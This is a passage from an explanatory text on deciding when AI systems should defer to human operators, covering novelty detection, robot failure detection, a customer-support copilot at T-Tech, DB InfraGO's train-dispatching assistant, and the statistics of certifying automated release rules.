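On another day, the same aircraft meets a headwind of 36 km/h, so it covers the ground at 324 km/h and takes 11.1 minutes. The predictor still gives 10 minutes, with the same confidence as before. Its error of 67 seconds is longer than the one-minute gap required between landings in the simplified task.

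Chow's rule doesn't help on a windy day if the predictor was trained only on calm ones. If the predictor was accurate on 99 percent of calm days, the system estimates a 1 percent chance of error and acts instead of deferring. Learning to defer has the same weakness, because its estimate of the controller's skill also comes from calm days. The controller may be far better than the predictor at allowing for wind, but the training examples contain no evidence of this.

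The predictor's inputs are the same on the calm day and the windy day, so no calculation based on those inputs alone can distinguish them. Developers have to add wind to the inputs or have someone else check it.

Even with wind among the inputs, the system's confidence may stay high. The wind was always close to zero in training, so the predictor could not learn what a higher value means. A system that chooses between answers can even become more confident in unfamiliar conditions, because softmax computes confidence by comparing the answers' scores with one another, without checking whether the input resembles the training data. If two answers score 2 and 0, the first gets 88 percent. An unfamiliar input may produce scores of 10 and 0, which gives the first answer more than 99.99 percent. *VOLTA* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this kind of confidence can become arbitrarily high on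 inputs unlike the training data.

Formal guarantees have a similar limit. *Classification with Reject Option* uses *conformal prediction*, which sets thresholds using cases with known answers that were left out of training. This can guarantee an error rate without assuming that the data follow a particular statistical pattern, but only if new cases come from the same source as the ones used to set the thresholds. A guarantee based on data from calm days, for example, does not extend to windy days.

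### Novelty detection

*Novelty detection* measures how much a situation resembles the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejecting a case because it is novel from rejecting it because it is ambiguous. A headwind is novel to a predictor trained only on calm days. Two aircraft due to land almost exactly one minute apart are ambiguous, because small chance events will determine whether they are too close. If the system has already been trained on thousands of such pairs, training on more would not make the next one easier to predict, but a new input, such as a more precise speed measurement, might.

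Hendrickx and colleagues describe three places to put the test for whether to reject a case. One is a separate filter that examines each case before it reaches the predictor. Developers can add such a filter to any existing predictor, and operators can easily see why it rejected a case. But the filter has no information about the predictor's mistakes, so it is mostly useful for detecting novel cases.

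A dependent test uses the predictor's output, so it can also catch ambiguous cases if the confidence measure is good. One example is a separately trained critic that checks drafts in customer support. In an integrated design, the same model predicts and rejects, as in Mozannar and Sontag's design, which adds "defer" to the model's possible answers.

A simple filter could measure how far a new case is from the most similar training cases. If every training day had winds below 5 knots, a day with 20 knots would stand out. *VOLTA* describes a method that combines softmax with an estimate of how common similar cases were in training. For cases far from the training data, the method gives all answers about the same probability, so the system would defer under Chow's rule.

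*Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) uses a faster test based only on the output. For each answer, it averages the softmax shares from past correct predictions, then flags any new output too far from that average. A cautious threshold is the smallest distance at which the system made an error in training. The test adds little computing time, but it will miss an unfamiliar case whose output resembles a normal, confident one.

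A system's confidence carries some information about whether an input is unfamiliar. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) compares six ways of training a system to recognise ten kinds of object in photographs. It also measures, again using AUROC, the chance that the system is less confident about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one. This was 86 to 87 percent when the unfamiliar images were photographs of other kinds of object, and 87 to 95 percent when they were pictures of house numbers, which are much less like the training images. Subtle changes are harder to detect, and a moderate headwind may be relatively subtle.

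A detector can score well on these figures even if most of its warnings are false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 arrivals are novel, and a detector catches 9 of them but also flags 10 percent of the ordinary ones. The controller gets 108 warnings, of which 99 are false. When novel cases are rare, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends a different measure that accounts for how many of the flagged cases are really novel.

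A system may handle an unfamiliar case correctly. For example, a predictor that divides distance by ground speed may be accurate in winds it has never encountered. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore treats detecting unfamiliar inputs and performing well on them as separate problems. A novelty detector would still send those windy cases to the controller, which is a reasonable precaution until developers have tested the predictor in such winds.

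### Detecting failure while a task is under way

A system can sometimes notice a problem by following a case over time. After two minutes in the headwind, the aircraft will have covered 10.8 km instead of 12. The predictor has no information about wind, but a program that compares the aircraft's progress with past arrivals could detect, with about nine minutes left, that something is wrong.

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv et al., 2025) applies this idea to robot arms. Its detector, FLOAT, compares a robot's attempt so far with successful human demonstrations of the same task. It matches moments in the attempt with moments in each demonstration and calculates the overall difference. The robot's score is its difference from the closest demonstration. If the score exceeds a threshold based on earlier successful attempts, the robot sends a request for help, which waits in a queue until a human operator is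 free.

The researchers tested FLOAT on pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. They report an average accuracy of nearly 95 percent, where accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of failures detected and the share of successful attempts that raised no false alarm. In a comparison with two other detectors, FLOAT scored 94.5 percent on the marbles but 80.2 percent on the mug, where it missed 22 percent of the failures. A detector that used only the robot's current situation scored 64.9 and 51.5 percent on the same two tasks.

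When a robot asks for help, it first retraces its movements to a point before things went wrong, while a person puts the objects back in place. The operator then guides the robot through the difficult part, and the system learns from the correction. Each task had three rounds of attempts, with more training after the first two. By the third round, the share of human intervention had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, an earlier system that a person has to watch continuously.

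ARMADA started with more interventions than Sirius because of the retracing, which gave it more room to reduce them. But its success rate also rose by an average of 25.9 percent, more than four times the gain with Sirius, so the robots needed less help without failing more often. The deferred cases had provided training examples from the situations where the robots had the most difficulty.

FLOAT sometimes raised a false alarm when a robot was slow but would have succeeded, and it sometimes detected early failures late. It reacts after a robot has gone off course rather than predicting that it will. If the robot is handling a mug, a late alarm means someone has to pick up the mug and start again. Aircraft can't return to an earlier point in their approach, so a similar detector for arrivals would need a lower threshold to give the controller enough time, and the controller would have to accept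 more false alarms.

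## Adding functions to the operator's software

Controllers can use a system's landing time predictions only once the predictions appear in their software. In functionality-based decomposition, *functions* are the things an operator can see or use, such as a landing time beside an aircraft or a button that sends an instruction. Bieger and Thórisson derive them mostly from the list of decisions and partly from the groups of situations, because both determine which functions are possible.

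The paper's example is an imaginary task with five decisions. Decisions 2 and 4 form one function, and decisions 3, 4 and 5 form another. Decision 2 has three features, but the first function needs only two of them, so developers can release it before the system has learned the third feature. Both functions use decision 4, so once the first function is ready, the system has to learn only decisions 3 and 5 for the second. Decision 1 draws on most of the others but belongs to neither function, so the operator keeps making it.

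### Four functions from one prediction

In arrival control, a single model that predicts landing times could support at least four functions.

| Function | What it needs besides the prediction | What a wrong prediction can do |
|---|---|---|
| Time displayed beside an aircraft | A place on the screen | Mislead a controller who relies on it |
| Conflict alert | A minimum gap between landings | Cause a false alarm or hide a real conflict |
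| Proposed command | A way to find and compare speed changes | Produce a bad proposal that the controller may accept |
| Button that sends the command | A data connection to the aircraft | Put a bad command into effect with one click |

In the four-aircraft example, B was going to land half a minute later than predicted. A time display would have shown 10.0 minutes instead of 10.5. An alert would still have been right, because B and C were too close either way. Slowing C down as proposed would have left it one second too close to B, and the controller could hardly have noticed this from the proposal alone. With the button, C's pilot would have received the faulty instruction as soon as the controller clicked it.

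Developers can therefore set a different standard of accuracy for each function. They might display the times while the predictor is still sometimes wrong by half a minute, but wait for a better version before adding the button. The four functions can't simply be ranked by danger, though. A controller can inspect a bad proposal but has nothing to inspect when an alert is missing, and may not look for the conflict after coming to rely on alerts.

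The functions also differ in how much uncertainty they can show. Bieger and Thórisson suggest that the predictor could give a confidence level or a range of possible times along with its best estimate. A display can show the whole range, but an alert either appears or doesn't, so developers have to decide how likely a conflict must be to trigger one. A list of possible conflicts, sorted by likelihood and urgency, would keep more of the information but take longer to read.

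One smaller function, listed in the full analysis of arrival control, would calculate the range of speeds at which an aircraft would still avoid a conflict. It needs only the predicted times and some arithmetic. It would help a controller in much the same way as Maastricht's coloured altitude menus, without proposing anything.

Each function also produces its own kind of feedback. Developers can compare a displayed landing time with the actual one, as long as nobody intervened. If the system proposes a command, the controller's response shows whether an expert agrees with it and, if not, what they would have done instead.

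### Customer support at T-Tech

The technology company T-Tech used this kind of feedback to automate part of its customer support. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), who built the system at the company, describe it in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*. T-Tech's operators chat with customers while working through procedures in the company's software, such as checking an account or processing a credit request. T-Tech introduces the system into this work in three stages: logging, copilot mode and selective automation. A new procedure can reach the last stage within two weeks.

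During logging, operators work as usual while the software records what they see and do. This typically takes a week, or at least one business cycle. Logging comes before shadow mode because shadow mode compares a trained system's choices with the operator's, and there is no trained system yet.

To make the recording usable by a language model, T-Tech's developers wrote rules that turn each screen into a text record in JSON, a format that stores information as labelled values. The record contains the last 30 chat messages, the customer's profile, the open procedure, any general announcements, and the buttons and fields the operator can use. Every button or field has an identifier. An entry might show that a button labelled "Replace card" has the identifier 17. If the operator clicks it, the next entry records a click on 17. Before training, the developers replace names, phone numbers and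 other personal details with placeholders.

Borovkov and colleagues chose this record over screenshots and the page's full code because it leaves out irrelevant detail and is less affected by changes to the layout. However, the system can't use anything the record omits, such as a photograph the customer has attached. Daily checks look for new or unknown screen elements, which could otherwise make the record incomplete without anyone noticing.

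### Predicting the next action

The *policy* is the model that predicts the operator's next action from the record. It chooses among nine kinds of action: sending a message, opening a procedure, clicking a button, four ways of filling in a form, closing the chat, and transferring the chat to a colleague. It also specifies details such as which button to click or what to write.

T-Tech trained the policy from Qwen2.5, an open language model with 7 billion parameters that was small enough to run quickly on the company's hardware. Before training on T-Tech's logs, the model chose the same full action as the operator in 10 percent of cases. After training, it chose the same full action in 65 percent of cases and the same kind of action, though not always with the same details, in 79 percent.

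Much larger models did worse when they had only a written prompt. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, chose the full action correctly in 33 percent of cases, and GPT-5.2 did so in 27 percent. Newer models have superseded both, so these figures are a poor guide to what a prompted model could do now. T-Tech also did not compare its policy with a complete agent that had the company's procedures written out for it, because Borovkov and colleagues thought building one would take too much engineering. The rise from 10 to 65 percent is better evidence for the value of the logs, because both figures come from the same model, with and without the logs.

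The logs contain useful information about how often operators take each action. When the developers made every kind of action appear equally often in the training data, accuracy fell at every amount of data they tried. With 4,000 examples, it fell from 56 to 51 percent.

In all these figures, an action counts as wrong if it differs from what the operator did, but operators can often handle a case in several acceptable ways. An operator might look at the customer's address before answering a question, while the policy answers first, and both could be fine. To find out whether operators would accept the policy's choice, T-Tech had to show it to them.

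### Copilot mode

In copilot mode, the policy works through the procedure and the operator supervises. T-Tech classes actions that affect the customer or the company, such as sending a message or ending the conversation, as *critical*, and the operator has to approve each one. The policy can carry out *non-critical* actions by itself, such as opening a screen to look something up.

Suppose a customer asks when a new bank card will arrive. The policy could open the customer's profile, find the delivery procedure and read the date without approval. It would then draft a reply and stop. If the operator accepts the draft, the software sends it. Otherwise, the operator takes over and works by hand until the next critical action. The policy then continues from the new state of the screen.

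Requiring approval only for critical actions saves the operator from approving every click, but it also means that operators give feedback only on those actions. If the policy opens the wrong screen, the developers find out only if the mistake leads to a bad message or another critical action that the operator rejects.

In one week of use, operators accepted 87 percent of proposed clicks, 85 percent of proposals to close a chat and 92 percent of proposed transfers, but only 51 percent of written messages. Unlike a click, which is either right or wrong, a message can have the right content and still seem too blunt to an operator.

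Borovkov and colleagues studied 9,370 rejections from four days to find the reasons. They sorted the rejections into seven groups by what the policy proposed and what the operator did, and human annotators examined 100 examples from each group. The percentages are estimates from those samples.

| Reason for rejection | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Error by the policy | 43.2% | Opening the wrong procedure, ignoring the latest question, closing a chat too early |
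| Acceptable action, but the operator preferred another | 37.2% | Softening a message, making an optional check first |
| Limits of the software | 6.9% | A customer's photograph, a phone call, news of an incident that isn't on the screen |
| Other | 12.7% | Rare cases with no clear pattern |

More than a third of the rejections therefore reflected preference or optional steps rather than mistakes, so the low acceptance rate for messages probably understates their quality. But many of the errors were serious. In a fifth of all rejections, the policy suggested closing the chat and the operator kept working on it.

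The developers also suspect that up to 26 percent of rejections resulted from how their software assembles and shortens the record, for instance by cutting out an important message. A better model would not prevent such rejections, so how a model is connected to the operator's software can limit a function as much as the model itself does.

### Learning from corrections

When an operator rejects a proposed action, the software stores what the operator did instead. Borovkov and colleagues added 40,000 of these corrections to 170,000 ordinary examples and retrained the policy. They measured accuracy by how often the policy matched the operator. Accuracy rose from 15 to 26 percent on cases where operators had rejected a proposal, and stayed at 71 percent on ordinary cases.

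They also tried *preference tuning*, in which the model trains on pairs of rejected actions and their corrections and learns to favour the corrections. This lowered accuracy from 76 percent to 70 percent with one method and 69 percent with another. In many pairs both actions were acceptable, so the model was partly learning operators' tastes. The pairs also came only from difficult moments, so the training data was less like everyday work.

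T-Tech also used the feedback to train a second model, called the *critic*. The critic receives the record and a proposed critical action, and estimates whether an operator would accept the action, as a score from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the software carries out the action. Otherwise, the operator gets the case.

A simpler design would use the policy's own confidence as the score. In a test on past cases, operators had accepted 74.7 percent of the actions approved by the critic, compared with 70.8 percent of those approved using the policy's confidence. Both methods found about 73 percent of the acceptable actions. The critic's advantage is modest, and the company has to train and run a second model to get it.

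The threshold depends on how reliable the company wants the automatic actions to be. Borovkov and colleagues give the example of a threshold at which operators would accept at least 90 percent of the critical actions that the critic approves. The developers first choose a threshold using copilot cases that they left out of training, then adjust it in live use.

The critic learns what operators accept, which can differ from what is correct. If operators often reword good messages, the critic will learn to defer such messages, and the company will lose some coverage. It is more worrying if busy operators accept wrong proposals without reading them, because the critic will then learn to approve similar ones.

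### Selective automation

Selective automation has two steps at T-Tech. In the first, calibration, the software carries out the critical actions that the critic approves during a conversation, but an operator always reviews the last one before the conversation ends. The operator can reject it and repair earlier mistakes. This lets the developers check the whole conversation, since actions that each seem plausible can still leave the customer's problem unsolved.

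In the second step, the software can complete whole conversations without an operator. The company may still require a person to approve the closing action until the system closes conversations reliably enough. After a deferral, the operator does the difficult part, and the policy then reads the new state of the screen and continues. One operator can therefore supervise several conversations at once and step in only when the critic's score is too low.

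The company also divides conversations by topic, a kind of feature-based decomposition, and trains a separate policy and critic for each. Topics with too few examples stay in copilot mode because the critic may be unreliable on them. A topic can also return to copilot mode if monitoring reveals a problem. Ordinary programmed rules are a further safeguard. For example, they can stop the policy if it keeps repeating the same actions.

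T-Tech ran three A/B tests of the system, randomly assigning each customer to one of two versions. The company measured operators' *active time*, the average number of seconds an operator spent working on each customer. A conversation without an operator counted as zero.

| Comparison | Customers per group | Days | Active time before | Active time with automation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
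| Operators without AI | 15,500 | 7 | 227 s | 139 s | 39% |
| Older chatbot with scripted steps | 77,000 | 32 | 125 s | 105 s | 16% |
| Same system with a person confirming the end | 17,000 | 7 | 188 s | 150 s | 20% |

All three reductions were statistically significant. Borovkov and colleagues report a 25 percent reduction for the last comparison, but the drop they give, from 187.66 to 150.13 seconds, is 20 percent.

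In the comparison with operators working without AI, the system completed 45 percent of conversations by itself and saved 88 seconds per customer, or about 380 hours of work a week for a group of that size. The comparison with the older chatbot, which is more relevant to a company that already has one, showed a saving of only 20 seconds per customer.

The 39 percent reduction is smaller than the 45 percent share of conversations automated. If every customer had one conversation, the conversations that still involved an operator averaged 253 seconds, compared with 227 seconds for all conversations in the other group. The system may have handled the shorter conversations, or operators may have needed extra time to catch up when they joined one halfway through. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

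The 45 percent also includes conversations in which the customer stopped replying. If the customer wrote again after the time limit, the software counted it as a new conversation. Some "automated" conversations may therefore have ended because the customer gave up. The figure for active time is more reliable because it totals the work for each customer, including any later conversations during the test.

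The company's quality department scored samples of 400 conversations a day from 0 to 100, using its normal rules for assessing staff. The evaluators did not know which version had handled each conversation. They deducted points for faults such as giving wrong information, failing to verify a customer's identity or closing a chat too early. None of the three tests found a statistically significant change in correctness, but the paper doesn't give the scores, so readers can't judge how large a decline the tests might have missed. A few serious errors among thousands of routine conversations can also leave the average almost unchanged.

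T-Tech evaluated its own system with private data, so nobody outside the company can repeat the tests. The operators' work also suits this method unusually well, because they follow standard procedures in software whose screens the company controls. Borovkov and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that the policy and critic may get worse in rare situations without much effect on the overall figures.

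The paper is inconsistent about how much the system may do alone. In the main text, the software carries out critical actions, including sending messages, once the critic approves them, but in the ethics statement, messages and irreversible account changes are high-risk actions that need a person's explicit approval. It is hard to see how the system could complete 45 percent of conversations without an operator if a person had to approve every message. Anyone copying the design would first have to decide whether the critic or the operator is the last check before a message reaches a customer.

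### Train dispatching at DB InfraGO

T-Tech put its function inside the software that operators already used. The German railway infrastructure company DB InfraGO initially put its assistant in a separate window, which made good recommendations harder to use. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes the design. The assistant supports train dispatchers, who oversee long stretches of track and decide, for example, which of two delayed trains should go first. Signallers then set the signals and points in their own smaller areas and are responsible for safety.

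The assistant takes a snapshot of the traffic and searches for a plan covering all the trains in an area, usually for the next 20 minutes. It chooses each train's route and speed, and the order of trains on shared track, to minimise total delay at passenger stops, taking the trains' priorities into account. Solving all the conflicts together avoids solutions that only create new conflicts further along the line.

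Most of this is mathematical optimisation rather than machine learning. DB InfraGO has to treat competing train companies equally, and Zieger and Richta argue that it would be hard to explain a learned system's choices or prove they were the best. A machine-learning model trained on earlier traffic situations supports the optimiser by suggesting likely speeds for some trains, which give it a starting point for its search. In her slides on the project, *Automatische Dispositions-Assistenz auf Basis des Produktionsmodells Betrieb (ADA-PMB)*, Richta (2025) puts the resulting performance gain at up to about 10 percent.

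In its 60 seconds, the optimiser finds better and better plans and calculates a limit that no plan could beat. If its best plan causes 100 minutes of delay in total, and it has proved that every plan would cause at least 92, then a better plan could reduce the delay by at most 8 percent. The assistant makes recommendations only if this figure is 10 percent or less. Otherwise, the dispatcher manages without them.

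This is a form of deferral that doesn't rely on a model's confidence, but it guarantees only that the plan is close to the best one for the data the optimiser received. If nobody has entered a track closure, the assistant may recommend a route that is shut. Railway Gazette's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* stresses the need for accurate data on maintenance and closures. Existing safety systems still carry out the final checks.

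Each recommendation lists the trains, the place and the time left to act. To use it, a dispatcher has to read it in the separate window, find the same trains in the main control system, decide whether it makes sense, and telephone the signaller. The company designed the assistant for stressful periods with many conflicts, but according to Zieger and Richta, these steps lead to dispatchers not carrying out recommendations, especially in those periods.

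The planned version would use the same recommendations in a different function. A warning symbol would appear in the main control system where two trains conflict. The dispatcher would click on the symbol to see the proposed solution, then accept or reject it. If they accepted, the proposal would go straight to the signaller, who could also accept or reject it. The dispatcher and signaller would need to phone each other only if they disagreed.

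Richta reports results from around Frankfurt for one kind of recommendation, the order in which trains should merge onto shared track. Trains ran as recommended about 70 percent of the time (7,183 times, compared with 3,048 times when they ran differently). When trains ran as recommended, their punctuality improved by an estimated 100 seconds on average, but the effect varied widely from place to place.

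These figures don't measure how much the assistant contributed. Dispatchers would have chosen some of the same solutions without it, and they may have rejected recommendations mainly in difficult situations, where delays tend to grow anyway. An experiment that randomly switched the recommendations on and off could isolate the assistant's effect. T-Tech's tests compared randomly assigned groups, so they are stronger evidence that the system caused the saving.

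DB InfraGO introduced the assistant area by area. It began in 2020 with part of Berlin's suburban network, where all the trains run at similar speeds, and in 2022 moved on to lines that carry long-distance, local and freight trains. The Berlin trial has since ended. In March 2025, a trial began on the line from Munich to Lindau. That summer, signallers there started using the recommendations directly on stretches that no dispatcher monitors, so the recommendations don't replace a dispatcher's call to the signaller.

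The company planned to add the assistant to the dispatchers' main screens by December 2026 and to replace the telephone calls with digital messages from 2027, according to Railway Gazette. Both steps depend on a new control system. Trackopedia's *Latest news on railway lines, railway infrastructure, track technology* notes that Germany's Federal Network Agency is responsible for checking that the assistant treats all train companies neutrally. Railway staff still make the final decision.

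### Doing the task or guiding the user

Dispatchers and support operators already know their jobs, but someone using unfamiliar software may need help with a task and also want to learn the software. *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants for such users. AutoCopilot tried to complete the user's whole request. GuidedCopilot gave step-by-step instructions with pictures of the relevant buttons, and offered to automate only simple or repetitive steps, such as sorting a column. The user decided when to run each automated step and could first correct the details the assistant had taken from the request.

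Twenty people used both assistants in Google Sheets and Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps. About half used spreadsheets frequently, and none had used Figma before. One spreadsheet task was to find the five best-selling products and chart their sales by region. A Figma task was to design a web page with a login section and a display of products.

| | AutoCopilot | GuidedCopilot |
|---|---|---|
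| People who finished the Sheets tasks | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| People who finished the Figma tasks | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Average share of the Sheets tasks completed | 35% | 88.5% |
| Average share of the Figma tasks completed | 20% | 55% |
| Trial-and-error attempts by all participants | 192 | 89 |

About three-quarters of the attempts with AutoCopilot involved undoing something it had done wrong. In one case, it coloured an entire spreadsheet instead of only the quantities above 40 in one column. With GuidedCopilot, only 15 percent of attempts were such corrections, and more than half were improvements, such as changing the size of a shape. Most participants felt more in control with GuidedCopilot, and 16 of the 20 thought it helped them learn the steps.

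Six people preferred full automation. Most of them were men who worked in computer science, and they were happy to take a rough draft and fix it. One participant over 55 also preferred it because they had little patience for experimenting.

The numbers are weaker evidence about full automation in general than they seem. Khurana and colleagues built AutoCopilot themselves with GPT-4, gave it a limited set of automatic functions, and intended it to make mistakes like those of commercial assistants at the time. It often failed on requests with several parts, and they had chosen tasks that needed several stages. An assistant that completed such tasks correctly might well have been faster than GuidedCopilot, though it would not have taught people how to use Figma. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of smaller automated steps from that of the instructions and pictures, because GuidedCopilot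 had all three.

A follow-up study with ten people using the image editor Photoshop explored how the guidance could adapt to the user. A researcher secretly stood in for the software, watching each person's progress and choosing which instructions to show. Experienced users liked being able to skip steps they had already done, while beginners liked being able to go back. Short clips showing where to click helped both groups. People seem to want fewer instructions as they learn a program, so a function that suits a beginner may soon get in the way.

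### How large a function should be

A function can automate one click or a whole conversation. Small functions are easier to check but interrupt the operator more often. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take five seconds by hand (the numbers are invented). With ten small functions, the operator spends three seconds checking each step and five seconds redoing any that are wrong. With one large function, they spend ten seconds checking the final result, but if any step is wrong, they need another 60 seconds to undo everything and do the job by hand. The table shows the average time for the job if errors are independent and the operator notices all of them.

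| Chance of an error in each step | By hand | Ten small functions | One large function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 s | 31 s | 21 s |
| 10% | 50 s | 35 s | 49 s |

The large function is much faster when each step is reliable. When a tenth of steps go wrong, about 65 percent of jobs contain at least one error, and the large function saves almost no time. AutoCopilot's users fared even worse because they spent much of their time undoing its work. At T-Tech, the steps were reliable enough that removing a person's final confirmation saved 38 seconds per customer.

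Where the function stops for approval matters more than how many steps it takes. T-Tech's copilot may take many steps between approvals, but it stops before any action that affects the customer. A wrong click before that point does little harm because nobody outside the company has seen it, whereas a message to the customer is difficult to take back. In arrival control, the equivalent would be a system that predicts times, looks for conflicts and tests solutions by itself, but stops before sending an instruction to a pilot.

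A function can also be too small to be useful. DB InfraGO's assistant did the difficult calculation, but the dispatcher still had to find the trains on another screen and make a telephone call. Connecting the recommendation to the control system may save the dispatcher more time than a better optimiser would, even without improving the recommendation itself. Developers should therefore measure a function's benefit from when the operator needs help to when the action is complete.

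An assistant can also offer several options instead of a single answer. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool for an electricity grid's control room. It shows several possible actions with evidence for and against each, and the operator chooses among them. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this to make better use of operators' expertise and to make operators less likely to accept suggestions blindly or reject them needlessly. Choosing among options takes longer than clicking "accept", so this design suits decisions that allow some time for thought. It might also have given T-Tech better feedback, because an operator who preferred one of two acceptable replies could have chosen it without marking the other as wrong.

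The best size for a function can also change over time. Bieger and Thórisson point out that small components are easier to verify formally, which matters if a regulator has to certify them. Once controllers accept nearly all proposed speed changes, developers could combine the alert, the proposal and the button into a larger function that resolves simple conflicts by itself, as long as controllers can switch off each part separately.

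## When to extend automation and when to withdraw it

Before an organisation lets a system send speed changes to pilots instead of only proposing them, it needs evidence that covers that decision, the situations in which the system will make it, and the version of the system it will use.

### From old records to live traffic

An *offline test* runs the system on past cases that developers kept out of its training. It takes little effort, and developers can repeat it for every new version. It works well for predicting landing times because the records contain the actual times, at least for aircraft whose approach nobody changed. For speed changes, developers can use the test to count how often the system and the controller disagree, but not to find out how the system's choice would have turned out.

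In a *simulation*, the system's instructions take effect, so developers can see the results. They can also create as many windy, rainy arrivals as they like. But 3,000 successful runs show only that the system works in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out ice, those runs provide no evidence about icy days.

Project Bluebird's researchers checked their simulator by replaying instructions that trainees had given at the NATS training college. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, the simulated aircraft were on average 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles from their recorded positions, depending on the exercise. That error is small compared with the required separation of 5 nautical miles. However, the recorded positions came from the college's own simulator, so the check compared one simulator with another.

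In shadow mode, the system runs on live traffic and records the instructions it would have given. This can reveal problems that don't show up in old records, such as data that arrive late or a situation nobody thought to simulate. But nobody carries out the system's instructions, so shadow mode can't show their effects. Suppose each instruction would make an aircraft land 5 seconds earlier than intended. In shadow mode the error stays at 5 seconds, because the controller's instructions determine where the aircraft is when the system makes its next choice. If the system were in charge, six such instructions could add up to an error of 30 seconds.

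Shadow mode gives no evidence about whether a controller would notice a bad instruction, because nobody acts on its output. Copilot mode gives some, but the operator rejects the bad proposals they notice before these have any consequences.

In a *limited release*, the system acts by itself in a few situations, such as calm mornings at one airport, with a controller ready to step in. Developers can observe real consequences for the first time. However, a small release produces few cases, and mostly easy ones if the organisation chooses quiet hours. When the controller overrides an instruction, nobody finds out whether the aircraft would have come too close. Counting every override as a failure is safer, although it makes the system look worse than it is. Controllers may also watch the system more closely during a trial than they will a year later.

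### How many cases are enough

If a system fails in 1 percent of cases, its chance of getting through 300 independent cases without a failure is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5 percent. Developers who observe no failures in 300 cases can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 1 percent. In general, if there are no failures in *n* cases, the highest error rate *p* that remains plausible is given by

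(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or approximately *p* = 3/*n*

With no failures in 3,000 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 0.1 percent. If one failure occurs, developers need about 475 cases instead of 300 to support an error rate below 1 percent.

Showing that a system succeeds in 99.999 percent of cases would take 300,000 cases without a failure. An airport with 1,000 arrivals a month would take 25 years to handle that many, and the success rate would still fall short of controllers' aim of preventing every crash.

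Rare groups of situations make the problem worse. The table shows how long developers would have to wait for enough arrivals in each of the four weather groups from the earlier example.

| Group | Arrivals a month | Time to collect 300 | Time to collect 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and dry | 700 | 13 days | 4 months |
| Windy and dry | 150 | 2 months | 20 months |
| Calm and rainy | 100 | 3 months | 2.5 years |
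| Windy and rainy | 50 | 6 months | 5 years |

Combining the groups is misleading. After three months without a failure, the airport has 3,000 successful arrivals, which suggests the overall error rate is below 0.1 percent. But only 150 of those arrivals happened in wind and rain, so the error rate in that group could still be as high as 2 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If 50 arrivals come on two stormy afternoons, those on the same afternoon share the wind, the runway and probably the controllers. A system that copes with one of them is likely to cope with the others, so the 50 arrivals may provide little more evidence than two independent cases.

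A model update can make much of this evidence obsolete. If developers retrain the system every month, each version handles only about 50 windy, rainy arrivals, and even a perfect record on those supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 6 percent. Retesting the new version on stored cases helps, but it has the same limits as any offline test. Developers can also update the system less often, or keep using the old version for the rare groups until the new one has built its own record.

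### Certifying a rule for releasing answers

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, use this kind of arithmetic to decide which cases a system may complete without review. One AI model, the generator, answers a question, and a second, the verifier, scores the answer from 0 to 1. If the score is too low, the generator uses the verifier's comments to try again. A release rule sets the score an answer needs and the number of attempts allowed. If no answer passes within the allowed attempts, a human expert gets the case, much as T-Tech's operators do when the critic's score is too low.

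The organisation chooses the highest error rate it will tolerate among released answers, α, and the risk it will accept of approving a rule that exceeds this rate, δ. With α at 5 percent and δ at 10 percent, there is at least a 90 percent chance that the chosen rule releases no more than 5 percent wrong answers. The method doesn't depend on the verifier's scores being accurate, because experts test the rule before it goes into use:

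1. A program takes a new task, picks one of the candidate score thresholds at random and runs the two models until an answer passes or they use up their attempts.
2. If an answer passes, an expert judges whether it is good enough. If none passes, the program still records the run. The pilot ends after a fixed number of expert judgements.
3. For each rule, the program counts the judged answers that the rule would have released, *R*, and the errors among them, *B*. An answer that passes on the third attempt counts for every rule with the same threshold and at least three attempts.
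4. The program calculates how likely it would be to find *B* errors or fewer in *R* answers if the true error rate were α. With no errors, this is (1 − α)^*R*. It approves the rule if the probability is small enough.
5. From the approved rules, the program selects the one that releases the largest share of tasks. The execution records provide this share, since they include the runs in which nothing passed. If the program approves no rule, experts keep all the work.

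Testing many rules at once makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck, so the method sets a stricter standard for each. With α at 5 percent and δ at 10 percent, 45 error-free answers would be enough to approve a rule tested alone. If the program is choosing among 30 rules, a rule that allows the maximum number of attempts may need up to 88.

The first of the paper's four theorems proves the guarantee, and the second shows that with enough evaluations the method finds the best safe rule on the list. The other two concern the number of evaluations needed, which depends mainly on the margin between the tolerated error rate and the system's real one. This number grows with 1/margin², so halving the margin requires about four times as many evaluations. Cho and Sun prove that no other method can avoid this, even with unlimited runs of the AI models, because more runs show only how often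 the verifier passes an answer, and an expert must judge whether the answer is good.

In a synthetic test with a 10 percent tolerance, a system with a 5 percent error rate needed 600 evaluations to have a 90 percent chance of reaching its automation target, while one with a 9 percent error rate needed 16,300. Evaluations also have to continue longer when two rules release nearly the same share of tasks, because it takes more execution records to determine which releases more.

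Cho and Sun then tried the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports, with up to ten attempts at each. The generator got 54 percent of answers right on the first attempt and 89 percent on the tenth, so releasing everything would have exceeded the 5 percent limit. Repeated high scores were not a reliable substitute for expert judgement. A rule requiring five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 released 77 percent of answers, and 5.7 percent of those were wrong. A rule requiring three consecutive perfect scores released only 1.3 percent of answers.

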